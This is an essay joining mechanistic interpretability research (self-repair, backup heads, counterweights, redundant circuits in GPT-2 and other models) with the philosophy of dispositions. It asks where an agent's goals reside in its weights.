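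We should not expect each dispositional attitude to have its own place in the weights. As Chalmers observes, a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and no network could store all of those beliefs separately. Some goals may also lack their own place in the weights. An agent that pursues keys only because they open doors might have no weights devoted to wanting keys, and its pursuit of them could follow from a more basic goal and what it has learned about doors.

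To read a goal from the weights, researchers would have to find the weights that connect the representation of a target to the choice of actions. They should be able to use those weights to predict whether the agent will approach, ignore or avoid the target in untested situations. Changing the weights should also change what the agent seeks without damaging its other abilities. After a successful edit, a probe would still detect the coin and the agent would still jump over obstacles, but the agent would no longer go out of its way to reach the coin. A large network may have no single number like *g* to change, especially if the agent relies on different components in different situations.

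## Backup components and self-repair

Suppose researchers find the weights that make an agent pursue coins and set them to zero. The agent may still pursue coins, because other parts of the network can make up for the loss. Researchers have studied this effect, called self-repair, mainly in language models predicting a single token, not in agents pursuing goals. But for any disposition, it raises the question of whether a component was part of the causal basis if removing it barely changes the behavior.

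### The discovery of self-repair

Wang and colleagues noticed self-repair in 2022, in their study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John. When they removed the name mover heads, backup heads did much of the copying instead. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so should favor networks with backup components.

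However, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the layer. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. At middle layers, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

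Some of this restoration came from attention layers that added more, and some from late MLPs that subtracted less. McGrath and colleagues illustrated the difference with two toy networks. In one, a second component outputs nothing while the first is working and supplies the missing value if the first fails. In the other, the second component always cancels what the first one adds.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed one attention head at a time from models of several families and tested the models on ordinary training text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

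Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, without any other component taking over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the effect to neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

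### How to find a dormant backup

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. On their prompts, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by an average of 2.57. Removing the three primary name movers reduced this margin by only 0.28. The table shows how much each group of heads added to the margin directly, before and after the removal.

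| Heads | Intact model | Primary heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The known backup heads tripled their contribution, but the other heads accounted for about half of the total compensation. The backup heads were also already active before they began compensating.

Removing heads one at a time understates this group's combined effect. The separate effects of removing each primary and each backup head add up to 0.67, but removing all 11 together reduces the margin by 1.30, 1.9 times as much.

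To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the primary heads and check which other heads become more important. They call this conditional co-ablation. The score of a head *u*, given a set *S* of primary heads, is

score(*u*) = effect of removing *u* when *S* is already gone − effect of removing *u* from the intact model

The effect is a measure of how much the model's whole output changes:

effect = Σ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²

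Here *v*ᵢ is the change in the logit of token *i*, *p*ᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and *v̄* is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The measure gives more weight to likely tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit does not affect it, because the probabilities stay the same. Researchers can compute the score without knowing the correct answer, but they have to choose *S*.

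Gong and colleagues used the score to rank the 141 heads outside the primary set. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking. Conditional co-ablation achieved 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score that uses only the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, gave 0.758, because heads that already mattered before the removal also ranked highly. Removing three heads other than the primary ones gave about 0.40, even when they were chosen to do similar damage. However, only four of the eight known backups were among the method's top eight heads.

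Scores based on the intact model face a problem that better measurement cannot solve. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let *q* be 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is gone. Two other components, *b* and *n*, both output 1. The network's output is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

and *n* is not connected to it. While *q* is 1, the output is 1 whatever *b* does. Removing *b* has no effect, and neither does changing it slightly. The same is true of *n*. Any score based only on a component's activation, its influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone must therefore rate *b* and *n* equally. Once the primary component is gone, the output is simply *b*, so removing *b* now reduces it from 1 to 0, while removing *n* still does nothing.

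Before the removal, *b* and *n* already have different connections, which someone who could read the weights would see, so the proof does not show that they are alike in every respect. Real backups also leave other traces in the intact model. For example, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the primary heads gives 0.93, almost as good as conditional co-ablation.

Another experiment confirmed that the known backups do some of the compensating. Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

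The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, the score was positively correlated with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method chose groups of heads that were more important than randomly selected groups, but one of the standard scores based on the intact model did slightly better on average.

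### Compensation as released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components that seem to compensate for an ablation are usually doing what they did before. On their account, these components were already opposing the signal that the ablation removed, and their opposition disappears along with it.

A deletion cannot easily distinguish this from a backup switching on, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the preference for the correct answer. They set the core's activation to

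*a* = *m* + *λ*(*a*₁ − *m*)

where *a*₁ is its normal activation on the statement, *m* is the midpoint between that and its activation on the paired statement, and *λ* is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the core as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, so a dose of *λ* sets the activation on the true statement to 3 + 2*λ*. Setting the neuron to zero, as many ablation studies do, is therefore a dose of −1.5. This does more than remove the signal, because it pushes the activation below its value on the false statement. For another pair of statements, the same ablation could be a very different dose.

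At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of components later in the network. They overwrote a component's activation with its value on the paired statement at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin for the correct answer fell. This contribution, *E*, is positive if the component supports the correct answer and negative if it opposes it. They found that it approximately followed a straight line:

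*E* = own + gain × *λ*

The "own" term is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal. The gain is how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its gain is negative and a relay if its gain is positive.

For one neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, the fitted values on true statements are −0.33 for "own" and −0.73 for the gain. The neuron therefore contributes −1.06 in the intact model and −0.33 at a dose of 0. It works against the correct answer in both cases, but less strongly at a dose of 0. A researcher who saw only the two contributions might mistake this difference for compensation by the neuron.

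Of the 81 components that the cores could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion may differ among other components, because the researchers selected ones whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The lines also predicted contributions at doses of ½ and −½, which were not used to fit them, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

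The size of a gain was partly predictable from the weights alone. Gains tended to be larger when the pattern the core writes to the residual stream more closely matched the pattern a later component reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the gain is a standing property of the network. However, this comparison does not show whether a gain is positive or negative.

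Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2 small, using two of the primary name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that this core could influence followed the law, and all seven had negative gains. The gain with the largest magnitude, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to make the correct name less likely. The next largest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads showed no reliable response. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the head with the largest gain.

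The main experiments cover only one task and one position in the text, and the law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. The extra doses lay between those used to fit the lines, so they test whether the response is smooth more than whether it is straight. A curve through the same three doses predicted the responses at the extra doses better than the lines did. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not ruled out components that respond to the core only once it is ablated.

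### How far the two accounts disagree

The two accounts are more similar than they seem. In Gong and colleagues' example, the backup adds (1 − *q*)*b* to the output, which is 1 − *q* when *b* equals 1. If *q* could take values between 0 and 1, its contribution would be a straight line in *q*, with an "own" term of 1 and a gain of −1. So a component can follow the kind of law Ahmad and colleagues propose and still contribute nothing in the intact network.

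A component with a negative gain can still support the behavior overall. A head with an "own" term of 0.2 and a gain of −0.1 contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.2 when the core carries no signal, so the core's signal reduces the head's support without reversing it. GPT-2's known backups resemble this head as a group, because their direct contribution was positive before the primary heads were removed. Ending a component's opposition could raise a negative contribution to zero, but it could not by itself triple a positive one.

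Some of the compensation in GPT-2 may nevertheless come from heads opposing the correct name less. The 133 other heads went from opposing it to supporting it, and they include the head with the largest negative gain.

Gong and colleagues' own data suggest that the backups respond gradually. When they weakened the primary heads in steps of 25%, the average effect of removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal. If the backups switched on only after the primary heads failed completely, the effect would have stayed near 0.047 until the last step.

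Gong and colleagues use head 6 of layer 10 as an example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the primary heads. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable gain for the same head. But they changed the signal instead of removing heads, and they included effects that pass through later components, so the two results may be compatible.

### A backup as a preempted cause

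Suppose Ann throws a stone and breaks a window. Ben was ready to throw one if she missed. Ben's readiness ensured that the window would break, but it did not break the window. Philosophers say that Ann's throw preempted Ben's.

A dormant backup is in the same position as Ben. In the small example, *b* outputs 1, which, given the rest of the network, is sufficient for the network to output 1 whether *q* is 1 or 0. But while the primary component is present, the network multiplies *b* by zero, so *b* plays no part in producing the output. Prior and colleagues require a causal basis to be operative as well as sufficient, so the dormant backup is not a basis of the behavior in the intact network, though it would become one if the primary component were gone.

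McKitrick's condition on causal efficacy requires a property to belong to a sufficient set that has no smaller sufficient subset. The backup's response forms such a set on its own, so it meets the condition even while it does nothing. Removing components one at a time does not show which one is operative either, because the output stays at 1 whether we remove the primary component or the backup. To find out, we have to follow the computation and check which component's output reaches the end.

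McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that produces it in the intact network or the circuit that compensates after that layer is ablated. Under the 1982 definition, the causal basis includes the original layer in the intact network and the compensating circuit in the ablated one.

Completeness means different things in philosophy and in research on circuits. A complete basis in Lewis's sense leaves out a fully dormant backup, because the backup does not help cause the response. A complete circuit in Wang and colleagues' sense has to include it, because their test compares the circuit with the model after components are removed from both. Gong and colleagues measured how far a circuit's response to losing its primary heads differed from the whole model's. Adding the top eight heads from their ranking reduced the difference from 0.47 to 0.24.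 The larger circuit is a better guide to the effects of damage, but this does not show that all the added heads contribute to the intact model's response.

GPT-2's known backups together already contribute 0.57 to the margin, so they are part of the complete basis of the model's current preference and are not a pure case of preemption. They can contribute more if the primary heads' signal is lost. This dormant capacity is itself a disposition, and its basis is in the weights before the loss occurs.

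### A counterweight's place in the basis

A component that opposes a behavior is still operative, so it has the same place in the basis as the two heads in GPT-2's circuit that make the correct name less likely. The component itself belongs in the basis if the manifestation is a response with a certain probability. If the manifestation is just a preference for the correct answer, the basis need only include the condition that the opposition is not too strong.

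Counterweights also change what we should infer when a deletion has little effect. In Rushing and Nanda's example, removing a head that adds *x* produces a net loss of only 0.3*x*, even though nothing replaces the head. If the behavior survives such a deletion, other components were already supporting it as part of its basis. The network has lost part of that basis without gaining a new one.

An engineer who wants to eliminate a goal has to find and remove any dormant backup that sustains it, but removing a counterweight mistaken for a backup could make the goal stronger. At a dose of 0, for example, overwriting the Gemma neuron as described above should raise the margin on true statements by about 0.33. The engineer therefore needs to know whether a component supports or opposes the behavior after the original basis is gone, and an increase in the component's contribution is not enough to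 show which.

### Whether the same disposition survives

Most of these experiments block the effect of a causal basis without removing the basis itself. Gong and colleagues left every weight in place and set the primary heads' outputs to zero while the model was running. The heads kept the property that normally helps cause the response, but the intervention blocked its effect, much as packing material blocks the effect of a glass's bonding. An engineer could remove the property by setting the heads' output weights to zero. The edited network would compute the same results as the ablated one, so the experiment still shows what would happen if that part of the basis were gone.

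We can apply Lewis's analysis from *Finkish Dispositions* to the network before and after such an edit. The intact network has a suitable property, which includes the primary heads' weights. The edited network lacks those weights but has a different suitable property, in which the backups play a larger part. Both networks are therefore disposed to prefer the correct name.

Lewis's condition that the object retain the property does little to distinguish a basis from a dormant backup. A network normally keeps all its weights while it processes a prompt, so it retains the backup's weights as well as the primary component's. If the analysis required only that the network would respond if it kept the property, the dormant backup would count as a basis, and so would a component with no connection to the output. The requirement that the property help cause the response excludes both. *Lewis' conditional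 analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* expresses this requirement in a simplified version of the analysis, which says that the object would respond "in virtue of" the property.

Lewis's glass, which swaps one basis for another when struck, is a similar case, but the edited network changes before the prompt arrives. Unlike the glass, the network therefore responds by manifesting a disposition it already had when the stimulus arrived.

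Whether the network has the same disposition after the edit depends on what a disposition is. If Armstrong is right that a disposition is identical to its basis, the network has lost one disposition and acquired another. If Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right that a disposition is the property of having some basis or other, the network can keep its original disposition.

For goal-dispositions, the second view is more natural. We attribute a goal to an agent because of what it tends to bring about, whatever the mechanism. If an edited agent still pursues coins wherever they lie, it would be strange to say that it has lost its disposition to pursue coins and gained a different one.

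But a disposition can survive in a weaker or narrower form. When Gong and colleagues removed all three primary heads and all eight known backups, GPT-2 still preferred the correct name on 71.4% of prompts. Similarly, an edited agent might still reach coins on open ground but not those on ledges. Researchers would have to test the agent in many situations to know how much of the original disposition remained.

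Even if the disposition is the same, the change of basis affects how the model responds to further removals. Removing GPT-2's primary heads leaves its preference almost as strong as before, but much easier to disrupt. Removing the eight backups reduces the margin by 0.30 in the intact model and by 1.02 once the primary heads are gone.

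## When several circuits each suffice

A network could contain several circuits that each seem to be enough for the same behavior. Unlike a dormant backup, which contributes nothing until another component fails, these circuits would all run in the intact network. It would then be unclear which of them is the behavior's causal basis, or whether the behavior has only one.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

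Trying every circuit is the surest way to find out how many suffice for a behavior, but this is feasible only in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For each possible circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and ran the circuit on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

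The 85 circuits may not be independent mechanisms. The test allowed circuits to share parts and to include unnecessary ones, so some may differ by only a connection or two.

The researchers also tried to describe each circuit as an arrangement of logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. If we count any activation above 0 as "on", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes whether both are. The weights are the same under either description, so the descriptions are rival explanations of what one set of weights does, and they do not give the network more than one basis.

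Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They counted a match as perfect if changing those neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions did not show which explanation was right.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring sparser circuits did not narrow the descriptions to one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced their number, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so one might hope to find fewer circuit descriptions in them.

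### Two circuits for Mary and John

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. Their search learns which of the model's roughly 32,500 connections between components to keep, and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. Each ranked the correct name higher every time, yet they shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the researchers found pairs of circuits with little overlap, all with accuracies above 91%. They also ran 20 searches for the task about Mary and John. Even without a penalty for overlap, only 20 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, which averaged 987 connections. With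 the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backups, and that none of them is *the* mechanism for the task. However, some of their other results suggest that the circuits are less independent than their small overlap implies.

When the researchers removed either of the two circuits and left the rest of the model in place, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections, so if the second were a separate mechanism that sufficed in the intact model, the model should have kept working. Either both circuits depend on the 96 connections they share, or the second works only when most of the model is switched off.

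The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three of those achieved 86.7%. Counting shared connections can therefore make two circuits look more different than they are, because a few shared connections may account for most of the accuracy.

The three connections run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 of layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. No single connection is necessary, just as no single unit is necessary when any two of three are enough.

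A circuit that works by itself may also work differently from the intact model. Wang and colleagues found two heads that make the correct name less likely, one of which is head 7 of layer 10. In the three-connection circuit, this head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends evenly to the whole sentence. Because "John" occurs twice, the head would then suppress it more than "Mary", which favors the right answer. In the full model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and suppresses that name instead.

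### How much depends on the search

Some of the variety comes from the methods researchers use to find circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads in each layer, although the heads are numbered arbitrarily. The value substituted for each removed connection mattered even more. At the same threshold, ACDC's circuits averaged 353 connections when removed connections carried values from another input, and 2,195 when they carried zero. Another method gave different circuits when only the names in the input sentences changed.

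None of these choices changes the model's weights, so the basis of its disposition cannot vary with them. If two searches find different circuits, the circuits may be two real alternatives or two samples from one large set of contributing connections.

The results also depend on what the circuit has to produce. A third method, Edge Pruning, finds circuits by optimization. Chen and colleagues ran it repeatedly, first requiring the circuit to produce only the right name. Of the 644 connections that appeared in any of these searches, 35 appeared in all of them. When the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every token, 226 of 787 did.

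A more exact requirement should make circuits more alike, as a simple example shows. Suppose 30 connections each add 0.2 to the margin for the correct name, and the model chooses that name if the margin is at least 2. Any ten connections suffice, which gives about 30 million different circuits of the smallest size. Reproducing the full model's margin of 6 takes all 30 connections, so only one circuit meets that requirement. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the contributions of connections add up approximately linearly and the decision has some margin to spare, many circuits with little overlap will give the same answer.

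### Changing an answer with 12 neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many individual neurons researchers must remove to change a model's answer, and whether removing others could have the same effect. The study started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", then answered "Simba" after the researchers removed 18 neurons. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so it is possible to test every one.

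The first experiment shows that removing neurons can give a misleading impression of their importance. A small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, the margin barely changed.

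The activations were nearly the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing the neurons removed a steady signal that the model relied on, but there was no sign that it carried information about Paris. The neurons may still belong to the complete basis of the model's disposition to answer correctly, because the model relied on their signal, but they don't explain why it chooses Paris over Stockholm. For eight of the ten questions, even this group contained separate subsets that each had at least half of its effect.

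The second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with the values they had for the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer flipped if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar".

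Overwriting all 12 neurons flipped the answer on 28 of the 32 questions tested across three models, and overwriting 12 random neurons never did. The table shows how many neurons were enough to flip the answer on the *Lion King* question, and how often two non-overlapping subsets could each flip an answer that the full group flipped.

| Model | Smallest subset that flips "Scar" to "Simba" | Questions with separate flipping subsets |
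|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher one. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cutoff of 4 came from looking at the first model's data.

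One would expect this pattern if the neurons' effects roughly add up, as Yavuz found. Suppose overwriting each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.8, any six neurons can flip the answer, so the group can be split into two separate sets of six that each suffice. If the margin is 4.2, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. Whether alternatives exist therefore depends on how close the model was to changing its answer, as well as on how its neurons are organized.

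These models are small, and each was tested on at most 11 questions. The subsets all come from 12 neurons that Yavuz had already selected, mostly for their individual effects, so there may be others elsewhere in the model. The interventions changed only the last position in the prompt. Yavuz identified separate subsets from the models' scores, without checking what text the models then produced.

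Another, more basic reason not to treat the subsets as alternative bases is that a subset that can change "Scar" to "Simba" may not be able to produce "Scar". If two circuits each sufficed for "Scar", disrupting one should normally leave the answer unchanged, because the other would still produce it. But in Yavuz's experiment, overwriting either subset changed the answer.

That does not prove that both subsets are necessary for "Scar", because the new activations also promoted the first-step answer. Overwriting all 12 neurons typically raised the score for that answer by 4.1 and lowered the score for the correct answer by 3.7. Even activations copied from an unrelated question lowered the margin considerably. The experiment shows which neurons can steer the model away from its answer. To learn which ones produce that answer, researchers would have to keep a subset intact and disrupt the rest.

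### Two rocks and one window

Whether two circuits could both be causal bases also depends on whether one event can have two operative sufficient conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson assumed that it cannot. They needed this assumption for the impotence thesis. A disposition's basis is already an operative sufficient condition for the manifestation, so on their assumption the disposition itself cannot be another. The same assumption would prevent two circuits from both being operative sufficient conditions for a single response.

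Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that such overdetermination is routine. When a large rock hits a window, its left and right halves may each be enough to break it. The halves arrive together because they are parts of one rock, whereas two vandals would need a rare coincidence to hit the window at the same instant with two rocks that were each enough to break it. Similarly, ten columns may support a roof that any five could hold up.

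The columns resemble the 30 connections in the earlier example. Many subsets would be enough, and all of them are active. They differ from a preempted backup because nothing interrupts their contributions.

Philosophers disagree about whether each rock causes the window to break or only the two together do. Schaffer thinks each does, because an uninterrupted process leads from each throw to the breaking and each vandal is to blame for it. Schaffer also asks what a single rock contributes if it is not a cause. If it contributes nothing, it is mysterious how two rocks together can break the window. If it contributes enough force to break the window on its own, it is hard to see why it is not a cause.

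Swanson's *Indeterminacy in Causation* proposes that there is no settled answer for either rock, although it is settled that one throw or the other mattered. Swanson objects that Schaffer's view makes this case look too much like one in which the window breaks only if both rocks hit it. Stopping one rock would save the window in that case, but not in Schaffer's. An engineer who wants to stop a behavior needs the same distinction, because disabling one of two circuits is enough only if the behavior requires both.

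Another possibility is that overdetermination disappears when we describe the effect precisely enough. Schaffer discusses Bunzl's argument that when two rocks shatter a window, each affects exactly how it shatters, so both are necessary for the shattering that occurs. *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) argues that this isn't true in every case. In a language model, a circuit that is redundant for the model's preference for "Mary" may still be necessary for the exact probability the model gives it.

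### One basis with overlapping parts

Suppose circuits A and B each suffice for a behavior and both contribute to it in the intact network. The combination of A and B then suffices too. If Prior and colleagues are right that only one sufficient condition can be operative, it must be the combination, because nothing favors A alone over B alone. If Schaffer is right that A, B and the combination can all be operative, the combination still qualifies. McKitrick also rejects the principle that one complete explanation rules out others.

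Lewis requires a causal basis to be complete. Neither A nor B is complete by itself, because each leaves out what the other contributes. The best answer is therefore that the network has one larger basis that includes both circuits. This is compatible with Swanson's proposal. It may be indeterminate whether A by itself counts as a cause, but the weights of both circuits belong to the complete basis.

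Someone who uses only the 1982 definition and accepts Schaffer's reply could still say that such a network has several bases. To show that a real network is like this, researchers would have to find that the behavior survives when either A or B alone is removed from the intact network, but disappears when both are removed. None of these studies shows this for two whole circuits in a language model. Chen and colleagues' circuits fail the test because removing either one reduced the model's performance to chance. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with everything else deleted, which does not show that the circuit would suffice whatever the rest of the network did.

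The complete basis may include many more connections than any one circuit does. Each of the 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found with the overlap penalty used about 3% of GPT-2's connections, but together the circuits used 7,382, or about 23%. The total grew as they found more circuits. Some of these connections may contribute nothing to the intact model's preference for the correct name, but those that do contribute are part of the complete basis of that preference, even if a circuit without them can also do the task.

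## Superposition and weights shared by many dispositions

One set of weights can contribute to many behaviors. An agent that pursues coins, picks up keys and jumps over obstacles may use largely the same weights for all three. If so, it is unclear what could make those weights the basis of its pursuit of coins in particular. Philosophers argued over a similar problem about beliefs in the 1990s, using very small networks as examples.

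### Sixteen statements in one network

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, people have no beliefs. They took no position on whether memory works this way.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither statement was in its training data.

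Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reconstructs the argument in four steps. In condensed form, they are:

1. No separate, identifiable part of the network represents any one statement.
2. So the representation of a particular statement plays no causal role in the network's computation.
3. But common sense holds that particular beliefs cause particular thoughts and actions.
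4. So if networks like this are the best models of human thinking, common-sense psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrate step 3 with Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer the butler is lying, and common sense assumes there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did. In Network A, each weight helps encode many statements, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask which stored statement played a causal role.

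They also trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no part of Network B seemed to correspond to the extra statement. But two networks trained separately can differ widely even if they learn the same things, so the comparison does not show that adding one statement requires widespread changes to the weights.

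The codes Ramsey and colleagues published for their statements allow a very local change to the weights. Each statement is a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, one for each input unit. In a standard network, an input of 0 adds nothing to the hidden units, so the weights from that input unit have no effect. "Dogs have fur" turns on eight input units and "Fish have fins" turns on six, with four in common. The two answers therefore depend on overlapping but not identical sets of weights.

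"Fish have eggs" activates two input units that are off for all the other statements. Eight weights connect these two units to the hidden units, and changing them cannot affect the other 16 answers. An engineer could set these weights in Network A so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have scales", which the network already classifies as true. Restoring the old weights would remove the new statement.

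This works because of an accident of the coding, and most of the statements have no input units of their own. Even for "Fish have eggs", the answer also depends on weights that other statements use, such as those from the hidden units to the output. But the example shows that a statement can depend on shared weights and still have part of its encoding to itself.

### Replies to the argument

Egan's main objection is to step 2. A representation spread over many weights can still have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that only a discrete part can be a cause. She compares a belief to the gene for sickle cell anemia. Geneticists say the gene causes the condition, although the complex of chemicals that makes it up may have no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could have a distinct role in psychology without corresponding to a distinct unit in a theory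 of networks.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, point out that the argument assumes that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, so is every other representation that the same units and connections encode. They offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though its encoding is distributed.

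The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for which beliefs cause an action. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* illustrates it with someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services. Her belief that there has been a crash caused the call, because she would not have called without it, but her belief that cats have fur did not, because she would have called anyway. The test does not require each belief to have its own discrete part.

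Stich objects that the test fails when another belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly count the belief about the train as idle. Ablation experiments have the same problem when a backup component compensates for the one removed.

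The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism mentions another reply, that networks like these are too weak to model basic features of cognition such as short-term memory. If so, they may reveal little about human beliefs. But this reply doesn't address the dispositions of artificial networks, which depend on shared weights whether or not the networks resemble people.

The reply most relevant to causal bases is that a long-standing belief is a disposition. On this view, Network A's belief that dogs have fur is its disposition to produce a certain pattern of activations when given that statement as input. Ramsey and colleagues credit Ned Block and Frank Jackson with something like this objection. Jackson also co-wrote the 1982 paper on dispositions.

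Ramsey and colleagues answer that such dispositions are not discrete states that can act independently, and that the disposition to produce one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the disposition to produce another. But according to the 1982 paper's impotence thesis, dispositions do not cause anything. Their bases are the causes, and the definition of a basis allows two dispositions to share one.

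### From beliefs to goals

Ramsey and colleagues say that their argument extends straightforwardly to other attitudes, and one of their examples involves desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. According to common sense, only one of these desires may have caused her to go there, even though the other would have been enough.

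An artificial agent could be in a similar position. Suppose it pursues both coins and keys, and a level has one of each at the right-hand end. We can easily show that the agent has both dispositions by placing the coin and the key in different levels. But when the agent runs to the right with both in view, we can still ask which disposition it is manifesting.

How well we can tell what each disposition contributes to a move depends on the network. Suppose it scores each move by adding 3 for every step nearer the coin and 1 for every step nearer the key, using separate weights. A step toward both then gets 3 points because of the coin and 1 because of the key, so we can say how much each disposition contributes. Suppose instead that coins and keys activate the same units, which mark a place as worth reaching, and that these units' response levels off when both objects are there. Removing either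 object alone might then make no difference to the score, and we would have no clear way to divide the credit between the two dispositions.

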